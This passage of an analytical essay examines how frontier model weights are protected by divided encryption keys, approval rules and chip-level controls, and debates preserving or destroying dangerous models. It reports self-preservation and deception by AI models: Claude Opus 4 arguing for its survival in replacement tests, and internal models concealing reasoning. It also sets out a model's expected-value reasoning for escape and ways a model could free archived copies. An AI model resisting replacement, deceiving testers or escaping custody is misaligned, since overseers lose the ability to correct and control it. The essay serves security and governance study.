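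The draft's control SC-28(3) calls for each chip that runs the model to keep its key in a hardware-protected store that the rest of the computer cannot read. This store holds the whole key rather than a share of it. Under SC-29, links between sites must pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that one company's mistake doesn't expose the traffic. Custodians could likewise keep their shares on devices from different manufacturers.

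The group behind the draft wants laboratories to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice falls short of that level, and on the present path AI will probably be automating AI research before laboratories reach it.

#### Industry and government guidance

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose *Issue Brief* recommends strong encryption such as AES-256 for stored weights, including backups. It also recommends "quorum-based access", in which two or more privileged administrators must cooperate on security-critical tasks. This definition doesn't require secret sharing, and two administrators who report to the same manager would satisfy it. The Forum based its advice on member companies' publications and conversations with their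 security staff, so the brief also gives some indication of what those companies do.

American government guidance on AI security is mostly voluntary too. NIST took comments on SP 800-239, a draft about AI data centres, until 25 September 2026. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* says that NIST's publications often end up in government contracts, and that the draft makes security a shared responsibility but gives more of it to the data centre's operator. Someone who splits a key usually worries that the operator may be dishonest or under pressure, so a standard that relies on the operator would not replace secret sharing.

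On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA (the American civilian cybersecurity agency) published ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that act against instructions. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies single out the copying of model weights as a concern. They also advise organisations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. That risk is a reason not to rely on approval software alone. An agent that finds a flaw in the approval service might get the key without any approvals, but it could not use that flaw to learn key shares kept on paper in five safes.

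### Legal duties and developers' own accounts

Legal requirements are less detailed than the standards. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to protect those models adequately against cyberattack. Companies can help show that they comply by signing a 2025 code of practice, which calls for 256-bit encryption with the keys stored in a security chip. A California law from the same year requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights but lets them choose the method. Neither law requires developers to split a key.

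Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, called for multi-party controls against insiders at the third of its safety levels, which are separate from RAND's. The company put that level into effect in May 2025 and reported more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorisation for access to weights. In the same month, it narrowed the level's scope to exclude sophisticated insiders. These include employees with standing access to systems that process the weights, who are best placed to get round two-party authorisation.

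OpenAI reported in 2024 that access to storage containing research weights required multi-party approval, that permissions expired after a set time, and that it kept credentials in key-management services. Google DeepMind recommended in its 2025 safety framework that security match RAND's levels 2 to 4, depending on how dangerous a model's abilities were. Neither account describes splitting a key.

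However, a company might divide its keys without telling anyone. RAND advises laboratories at level 4 to treat details of how they protect their weights as sensitive, so outsiders can't infer much from what a company leaves out.

Practice seems to have lagged behind the guidance. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) informally estimated that most leading laboratories were around the end of level 2 and moving into level 3, with some much lower. She said researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, which RAND rules out from level 2 upwards. These were her impressions from working with the companies, and they are now a year and a half old.

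Independent checks would be better evidence. RAND asks for a review by an accredited outside organisation at level 2 and above, and the Forum encourages voluntary audits. The draft SL5 standard allows a company's own security chief to certify its buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues list whether this gives meaningful assurance as an open question. RAND has also studied how the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries enforce security standards, to find lessons for AI.

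General audits may not show who can use a key. An auditor could test this directly by encrypting a dummy model under the normal rules, telling every approver to refuse, and asking the administrators to decrypt it anyway. If they succeed, they can bypass the approval rule. The auditor should also ask the chief executive to order a change to the rule, and see who can refuse.

### Two incidents in October 2026

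On 9 October 2026, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested...* (2026).

If the accusation is true, the target was conversation, which no form of key custody protects. A hidden recorder could not capture a share that stayed in a safe, but it could still help someone who wanted the weights. It might pick up a passphrase read aloud, or the date of the next opening and the names of those attending.

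eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (2026) reported that, in the same month, a security start-up called Cathedral announced that its AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours, through another company's software. Cathedral said the agents had reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but not model weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its programme for reporting security flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

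Neither company found that anyone had taken weights, so the incidents don't show that approval rules failed. Anthropic's separation of weights from business systems may have worked as intended, or the intruders may not have tried to reach the weights.

The intrusion is more informative about suppliers. Approval rules often depend on ordinary business software, such as the staff directory that lists officers and the messaging service that delivers requests. An intruder who could change the directory might appoint three new officers, and one who could only read messages would learn how to write a convincing request. With a divided key, the first attack fails because the new officers have no shares, but the second could still work because custodians can also be deceived.

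### Matching the rule to the model

For models in constant use, it is more practical for people to approve a list of conditions than to approve each reload. Suppose a commercial model runs on 3,000 machines and each reloads it once a month. That makes 100 reloads a day, so a three-person rule would need 300 approvals a day. People who approve requests at that rate stop reading them. If they instead approve a list of conditions, such as the signed list in the Weight Custody Manifest, software can check each machine against it.

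Approval software also logs who asked for what, and can withdraw a departing employee's access within minutes. Secret sharing produces no such log. Custodians can write down each opening they attend, but if three of them meet in secret, there may be no record.

A divided key can also restrict administrators and owners, as long as enough custodians are outside the owner's control and the model stays encrypted. An administrator might be able to edit an approval rule, but not the polynomial that determines how many shares are needed to recover the key.

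A laboratory can combine automatic checks with shared control. A hardware security module holds the whole key and checks machines automatically, but accepts a new list of conditions only when three of five outside custodians activate it with their smartcards. The module's manufacturer could still bypass the custodians, and so could anyone who breaks into an approved machine. But an administrator couldn't secretly change the conditions to admit another machine, and the service could keep running at night without the custodians' help.

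| Type of model | Better arrangement | Main reason | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| In daily service | Approved conditions, checked by software, with divided power to change them | Machines reload the model too often for people to take part | Theft from a running machine |
| Retired | Divided key with a low threshold | Openings are rare, and the owner wants to keep the model for decades | Custodians who leave or lose their shares |
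| Hazardous research model | Divided key with a high threshold and outside custodians | A leak would do more harm than losing the model | Theft during an experiment |

The two divided keys need different thresholds. This example uses seven shares and, as in the earlier comparison of schemes, independent 10% risks of loss and theft for each share. With a 3-of-7 scheme, the owner has a 0.02% chance of losing the key and a thief has a 2.6% chance of getting it. With a 5-of-7 scheme, the owner's chance of losing it rises to 2.6% and the thief's chance of getting it falls to 0.02%.

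The first scheme suits a retired model that is no longer dangerous. Anthropic, for example, has promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, so losing them permanently would break that promise. If a retired model could still do serious harm, its owner would need a higher threshold and more shares. The second scheme suits a model that researchers deliberately made unsafe, since they can usually make another.

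Hazardous models also need rules for while they are decrypted. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, identify seven security risks in letting outside evaluators test models, including theft of the model and access that continues after the work ends. Time limits are among the principles they build on. Custodians can refuse to decrypt the model for a second experiment, but they can't enforce a deadline on the first once the machine has the key. To enforce a deadline, the laboratory needs approval software that ends the session on time, an isolated machine, and someone to check afterwards that the machine has erased both the key and the weights.

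## Arguments over joint custody, preservation and destruction

No government or company has publicly tried dividing the key to a model's encrypted weights among several states, or storing a misaligned model (one with goals its developer didn't intend) to reward it later. Without such examples, the best way to judge these proposals is to test their assumptions.

### Nine governments and one key

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, sketches a joint project modelled on Intelsat, which governments founded in the 1960s to run a global satellite network. Its nine founding members would be the intelligence-sharing "Five Eyes" countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries essential to making advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany).

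Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes that, "if technically feasible", the project would encrypt its models' weights, give each founder a part, and decrypt them only if two-thirds of the founders agreed. This is meant to guard against the United States taking over the project once it has built AGI. A footnote in this newsletter edition of the note suggests Shamir's scheme. The author calls the note work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong.

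Two-thirds of nine is six, so any four founders form a blocking group.

| Group | Shares | Can open the model | Can destroy the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 1 | No | No |
| The four chip-making countries | 4 | No | Yes |
| Five Eyes | 5 | No | Yes |
| Everyone except the United States | 8 | Yes | Yes |

The United States would need five more shares to open the model on its own authority. If it had an independent 10% chance of getting each of the other eight by theft or pressure, it would succeed about 0.04% of the time. But countries that share intelligence may also use the same systems to protect it. If a single event with a 10% chance gave the United States all four of its intelligence partners' shares, it would need only one more, and its chance of success would be 3.4%, about eighty times as high.

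The key would also follow a different rule from the project's votes. Deploying a model would require two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders. The United States would have 52% of the votes, so the other founders could not deploy a model without its consent. A plain 6-of-9 key would not give it this veto, because 28 of the 84 possible groups of six founders exclude the United States.

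A dealer could build in the veto with the missile-battery arrangement, putting the United States in the commander's place and dividing the other number among the remaining eight with a 5-of-8 scheme. Opening the model would then take the United States and five others. But the United States could also destroy the key by itself, which is a drawback because the scheme is meant to restrain it. Under the plain rule, the allies could also still open the model if the United States withdrew, provided they had kept a copy of the ciphertext.

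### Half the computers in one country

The project would put half of its computing power in the United States, and the chips there would need decrypted weights to run a model. Forethought gives the example of the United States seizing the data centres after the project creates AGI. The weights would already be in the machines' memory, so the shares in Berlin and Tokyo would not protect them. The project also plans to sell access to its models, so they would be running most of the time.

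The weights would be exposed even earlier, during training. The project would hire a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind to develop its models, and whoever controlled the training machines could copy the weights before anyone encrypted them. Training in Canada or Japan instead would give that country the same opportunity.

Forethought's other safeguard is a set of kill switches in the data centres, which the leaders of all the founding countries could use. The switches and the divided key work better together than separately, because cutting the power clears the decrypted weights from memory and the divided key then stops anyone from loading them again without a quorum. But a government planning a takeover would copy the decrypted weights to a disk before the power was cut. The switches also create a risk of needless shutdowns. If any leader could use them alone, and each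 had a 2% chance per year of doing so by mistake or in a panic, somebody would shut the project down about one year in six.

Forethought concedes that the United States might refuse kill switches. In a milder variant, each founder would own some of the chips and be free to destroy them. Destroying them would deprive a defector of computing power, but the American chips would keep running with the weights on them.

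The 6-of-9 rule can protect a model in storage, such as one that the founders have finished but not yet deployed, or have decided is too dangerous to use. This protection could matter a great deal if the founders disagreed about deployment, as long as the training site kept no copy. The rule would not stop the host country from keeping a model already in service.

### Signing the rules for chips

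Governments could instead share control over the chips. One proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), would add a second processor to AI chips, inside a casing designed to reveal or respond to tampering. This processor would check what the chip is doing and could stop it. Several governments would jointly sign the rules it enforces. A rule might, for example, forbid training above a certain size unless the model had passed safety checks.

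Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, set out how a chip would check a new set of rules:

1. It calculates a fingerprint of the update.
2. It ignores signatures from anyone who isn't on its list of signers, and counts each signer only once.
3. It checks each remaining signature against that signer's public key.
4. It installs the update if at least *k* of the *n* signers have signed.

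This is multi-party approval enforced by hardware. Nobody holds a share, and a signer who loses a key can get a new one if enough of the others sign an update to the list. More importantly, the chip would keep enforcing the rules while the model ran, whereas custodians of a divided key have no further say once a machine has the key.

Choosing the threshold is as awkward as it is with shares. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, lean towards requiring all of a few major powers to sign the rules. With a lower threshold, the others could combine to write rules that slowed down one country's chips. The rules also have to expire, perhaps every three months, because otherwise a country could avoid stricter rules by never installing them. But if chips lock when their rules expire and every signature is required, a single government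 could shut down the world's AI chips by refusing to sign new rules.

The proposed remedy is to let a majority of signers extend the existing rules. With three signers, an extension would need two signatures, so two signers could withhold theirs to extract concessions from the third. If one signature were enough, a government could publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres.

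Aarne and Petrie also consider whether such vetoes could be useful. If each bloc could disable much of the others' computing power by withholding licences, a country falling behind could use the threat to bargain for a slowdown or a share of the technology. Forethought's kill switches would give the smaller founders similar leverage.

All of this depends on chips that can withstand attack by a state with unlimited access to them. Among other checks, Aarne and Petrie suggest taking one in every thousand finished devices for detailed testing. This gives a 63% chance of detecting the tampering if 1,000 devices have been altered. But they point out that stealing a model might take only one compromised device, which the same sampling would have a 0.1% chance of catching. The method is much better suited to detecting a large forbidden training run than to keeping weights secret.

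A government that found a way around the rules could refuse to sign any changes, leaving every other country bound by rules that it could evade. A country that makes its own chips could also leave the agreement by going back to ordinary ones, although this would be slow enough for others to notice and respond.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with the technology built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace ordinary ones in leading AI development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), an earlier part of the same series, describes the original idea of chips that enforce multilateral rules automatically, have no bugs and cannot be tampered with. It judges that key parts of this idea are infeasible at first, for both technical and political reasons.

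### Promising to keep old models

The argument about destruction has centred on a promise not to destroy. In November 2025, Anthropic, in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), undertook to keep the weights of every model it has released, and of every model it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It gave four reasons:

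- Some of its models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. In fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival, and resorted to misaligned behaviour when it had no other option.
- Some users value particular models.
- Researchers can still learn from old models.
- Models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. Anthropic called this the most speculative reason.

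The company also promised to interview models before retiring them and to record any preferences they express, but not to act on those preferences.

Keeping one copy of a model's weights is cheap. Saad, in *Model weight preservation*, asked three chatbots to estimate the annual cost of storing one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each gave a figure below $100. Paying people to look after shares of the key would probably cost far more than the storage.

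A divided key could strengthen the promise in one respect, by letting it outlast the company. If Anthropic went bankrupt, its creditors might sell or delete the weights. Outside custodians who held both the ciphertext and the shares could prevent deletion, and could keep a buyer from reading the weights as long as the sale included no decrypted copy. Anthropic would have to decide in advance who could ask the custodians to decrypt a model after the company was gone.

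The words about internal use have become more important since 2025. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic staff were making heavy use of an unreleased system called Model 2 for coding and other work, and the company had no plans to release it. On a natural reading, the promise covers Model 2, so it may oblige the company to keep some of its most capable models, including any it considers too dangerous to release.

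### A model too dangerous to keep

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström raised this problem soon after the announcement. In *On model weight preservation*, he accepts that old models are useful for research and thinks some precaution about their welfare is reasonable. But he rejects the argument from bad behaviour in tests, arguing that if people adopt a policy because an AI might otherwise become dangerous, they should never have built that AI.

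His main objection is that safety testing might miss a danger serious enough to justify destroying a model's weights. A capable model may hide its abilities from testers, and users have often found new abilities months after a release. He imagines Anthropic discovering that a model already in service is extremely good at designing biological weapons, breaking into computers or improving itself. The company would have to shut it down at once, and keeping the weights might be reckless, because an outsider could steal them, or the model or a related one could smuggle them out. He concludes that Anthropic should then break its promise, and that this scenario is plausible enough that it shouldn't have made the promise.

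A year later, some staff at leading companies had similar worries. More than two dozen sources for Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, described a widening gap between what the models can do and what people can control. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some wanted training to stop. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that some internal models had concealed their reasoning or given misleading explanations during safety tests.

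OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. It had also delayed training a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

These reports make Häggström's scenario more plausible, but they are about releasing models, and a company can withhold a model without destroying it. They also describe models that staff are using, and a divided key does little to protect a model in use.

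Häggström's readers suggested compromises between keeping and deleting a dangerous model. One proposed moving it to an isolated, offline facility where researchers could study it for a limited time before permanently deleting it on a fixed date. Another compared it to the smallpox samples that laboratories keep under guard, and suggested encrypting the weights and burying them. Häggström replied that this might make sense in some circumstances, but that the company would have to weigh what it could learn against the risk of theft. He still objected that an earlier promise to keep the weights would distort that judgement.

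Secret sharing is well suited to postponing a decision about whether to destroy a model. The company can switch the model off, erase the decrypted copies and leave the ciphertext locked while people argue about what to do. The custodians can still destroy their shares later if the decision is to destroy the model, which can't be undone. Storing the shares in devices that erase themselves on a set date would impose a deadline on the decision.

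However, researchers have to open the model to learn from it, and a divided key gives the least protection while the model is open. If each opening carries a 0.5% risk of someone copying the weights, ten openings carry a risk of almost 5%. In the earlier example, the chance of a thief collecting five of seven shares was only 0.02%. Never opening the model would be much safer, but then there would be little reason to keep it. This favours doing a fixed list of experiments in one guarded session and then deciding whether to keep the weights.

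### Exceptions to the promise

Saad, a philosopher who supports Anthropic's promise as a precedent, finds Häggström's concern fairly compelling. One reply is that an unbreakable promise would help people make deals with misaligned AI systems. Saad doubts that anyone would believe such a promise, and expects one with safety exceptions to be more credible. This seems right, because most people would expect a company to delete a model that was about to help someone start an epidemic, whatever it had promised. An absolute promise therefore gives them a reason to doubt the company's other statements.

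The exception is difficult to draft. If the company may delete any model it considers dangerous, the promise fails for the misaligned models whose cooperation it was meant to win. A narrower exception could allow deletion only when theft of the stored file was likely and the custodians couldn't prevent it, so a model's bad conduct would not be grounds for deletion. But this version would leave Häggström's extremely dangerous model in storage until the threat of theft was already serious, when it might be too late to destroy every copy.

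Dividing the key among outside custodians could make an exception to a promise to preserve models more believable. The custodians would judge whether the conditions for destruction were met, so the company couldn't use the exception to get rid of an embarrassing model. This works only if the custodians also have the ciphertext, since the company could otherwise delete that instead. Even then, a group of custodians large enough to block reconstruction of the key could ignore the conditions and destroy their shares.

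### Storage as a reward for cooperation

A bolder argument is that developers should keep misaligned models so that they can reward them later. A model with goals its developer wouldn't approve of can try to escape, or it can help researchers develop methods that will expose it. Such a model has nothing to gain by helping if developers delete every misaligned model they find, but if they store it, a wealthier and safer society could one day run it again and give it some of what it wanted.

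To see when this might work, suppose the model has a 20% chance of escaping and values a successful escape at 1 and a failed one at 0. Suppose it also thinks there is a 50% chance that people will keep their word.

| What the model wants | Value of a modest reward | Value of cooperating | Value of trying to escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something cheap, such as its own computer left running | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.2 |
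| As much of the world as possible | 0.000001 | 0.0000005 | 0.2 |

Only the first model would cooperate. The argument therefore applies only to models with goals that take few resources to satisfy, as its author acknowledged in the original forum post. It also requires that the model doesn't mind being frozen and restarted elsewhere, that developers catch some escape attempts but not all, and that they have no reliable way to detect misalignment directly. The author thought these conditions were unlikely to all hold at once, but that storing the models was cheap enough to be worth doing anyway.

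The reward must also depend on how the model behaves. If people eventually rewarded every stored model, including those that had tried to escape, the first model's expected value from trying to escape would be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.56, more than the 0.45 it gets by cooperating. A promise to preserve all models, like Anthropic's, keeps a later reward possible but gives a model no reason to behave well.

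Saad questions whether storage would give a model anything it wanted. If someone kept your DNA and used it after your death to create a happy person with the same genes, you wouldn't have survived. Weights record much more of a model's psychology than DNA does of a person's, but Saad argues that this doesn't settle it, because a perfect double in a distant galaxy wouldn't help you survive either. If what matters morally is one running copy, or one conversation, an archived file may not preserve it. A model convinced by this reasoning would have little reason to value storage. When Saad asked two Claude models, they said they would rather have their weights modified than preserved exactly.

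Developers could test whether promising to keep models' weights reduces misbehavior. They could run the scenarios in which models misbehave when they face replacement, tell only some of the models that their weights will be kept, and compare the results. But a model that suspected a test might behave differently in real life, so a good result would be only weak evidence.

Storage could even make escape easier. A model might build a smaller helper to take control of a data centre and release the original from the archive. A hostile AI could also promise to free the stored models in return for their help. Optimists reply that stored models would want people to stay in charge, because only people had promised to revive them, but this reason would no longer hold if someone else made them a better offer.

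A divided key would stop a helper that could steal files but couldn't obtain a quorum of shares, though not one powerful enough to threaten the custodians. It also makes only part of the bargain more credible, because custodians can keep a model recoverable but can't guarantee that anyone will run it in fifty years or treat it well.

### Archives that are slow to open

Another proposal is to encrypt archived models so that opening them takes a calculation that is infeasible now but manageable later. One simple method is to erase part of the key. If the owner destroys 80 bits of a 256-bit key, anyone who wants to read the file has to try up to 2⁸⁰ combinations (about 1.2 × 10²⁴). At a million billion guesses a second, trying them all would take about 38 years.

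The delay depends on future computing power, which is hard to forecast. With machines a thousand times faster, the same search would take at most two weeks. Erasing another ten bits would offset that, but would extend the wait to about 39,000 years if the faster machines never came. The method also gives the model to whoever has the most computing power, which could be a hostile state or another AI.

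Combining the puzzle with secret sharing removes that second weakness. The owner again splits the data key into two numbers, but locks one behind the puzzle and divides the other among custodians. Decrypting the model then requires both the puzzle's solution and a quorum of custodians, so solving the puzzle early isn't enough, and custodians who conspire still have to wait. The custodians can also destroy the model at any time by destroying their shares. But nobody can study the model until the puzzle is solved, so this suits people who want to reward a model decades from now much better than those who want to learn from it this year.

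### Proving that a model still exists

A company that promises to preserve a model could quietly delete the file. A 2026 proposal would have laboratories regularly publish a short mathematical proof that they still hold the file. The method, called proof of retrievability, doesn't involve sending the file to anyone.

In a simple version, the laboratory cuts the ciphertext into millions of pieces and calculates a fingerprint of each. It then combines the fingerprints in pairs, and those results in pairs, until a single fingerprint is left, which it publishes. For each later check, an unpredictable random number selects 100 pieces. The laboratory produces them, along with the few fingerprints that anyone needs to connect them to the published one.

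A laboratory that had lost 10% of the pieces would pass such a check only 0.003% of the time. A laboratory that had lost a single piece would almost certainly pass, so the laboratory first adds enough spare data to rebuild the file from any 90% of the pieces. In more refined versions, it sends one short combined answer instead of the pieces, so that repeated checks don't gradually make the ciphertext public.

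The proposal acknowledges that a laboratory could register a file of zeros instead of the real model and keep it for decades. An outside auditor would have to confirm at the start that the file was genuine, for example by watching the laboratory test the model and then encrypt it.

If the key is divided and three of five custodians have burned their shares, the laboratory could still prove every month that it holds the encrypted file, but nobody could ever read it. The custodians would therefore need to pass a check too, such as the yearly exercise of decrypting a harmless message with their real shares. Together, the two checks would give good evidence that someone could still restore the model.

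A promise to preserve a model is therefore much easier to check than a promise to destroy it, since a laboratory can't prove that no other copy exists, and neither can a custodian who burns a share. This favours making promises to preserve models in public, but it also means that nobody could verify Häggström's preferred outcome. A government told that a rival had destroyed a dangerous model would have to take the rival's word for it.

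### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about how likely theft is. Suppose that a leak would do $1 trillion of damage, that a thief already has the ciphertext, and that opening the model takes five of seven shares. If each share independently has a 10% chance of being stolen, the expected damage is about $180 million. An additional 1% chance that one event exposes every share raises it to about $10 billion. Nobody has the data to determine which figure is closer. Someone who believes the first could reasonably keep the model for research, while someone who believes the second would think keeping it for the same research far too dangerous.

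People also differ on how much they expect to learn from studying a dangerous model, and how soon. The model should become less worth stealing as others catch up. If the computing power needed to match it kept halving every eight months, the rate reported earlier for language models, a rival would need only a sixty-fourth as much after four years. The danger from theft would then be greatest in the first few years. But the research may also be most valuable in those years, since it is meant to help with the next models, so the passage of time doesn't clearly favor either keeping the model or destroying it. An owner could make the choice easier by listing the questions that only this model can answer. If a less capable model would do for the experiments, there is little reason to keep the dangerous one.

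People who want to preserve models worry that a custodian will lose a share, while people who want to be able to destroy them worry that a custodian will secretly keep a copy. Issuing more shares can ease this conflict, but there may not be enough independent people or institutions willing to serve as custodians for decades.

Whether promises are credible may be the hardest of these questions to answer, because the promises must convince several audiences. Users and researchers can rely on published proofs that a file still exists. Allied governments would want their own shares and evidence that nobody had copied the weights during training. A misaligned model would have to trust, based on what its developers chose to tell it, that people it would never meet would keep a bargain once they no longer needed its help.
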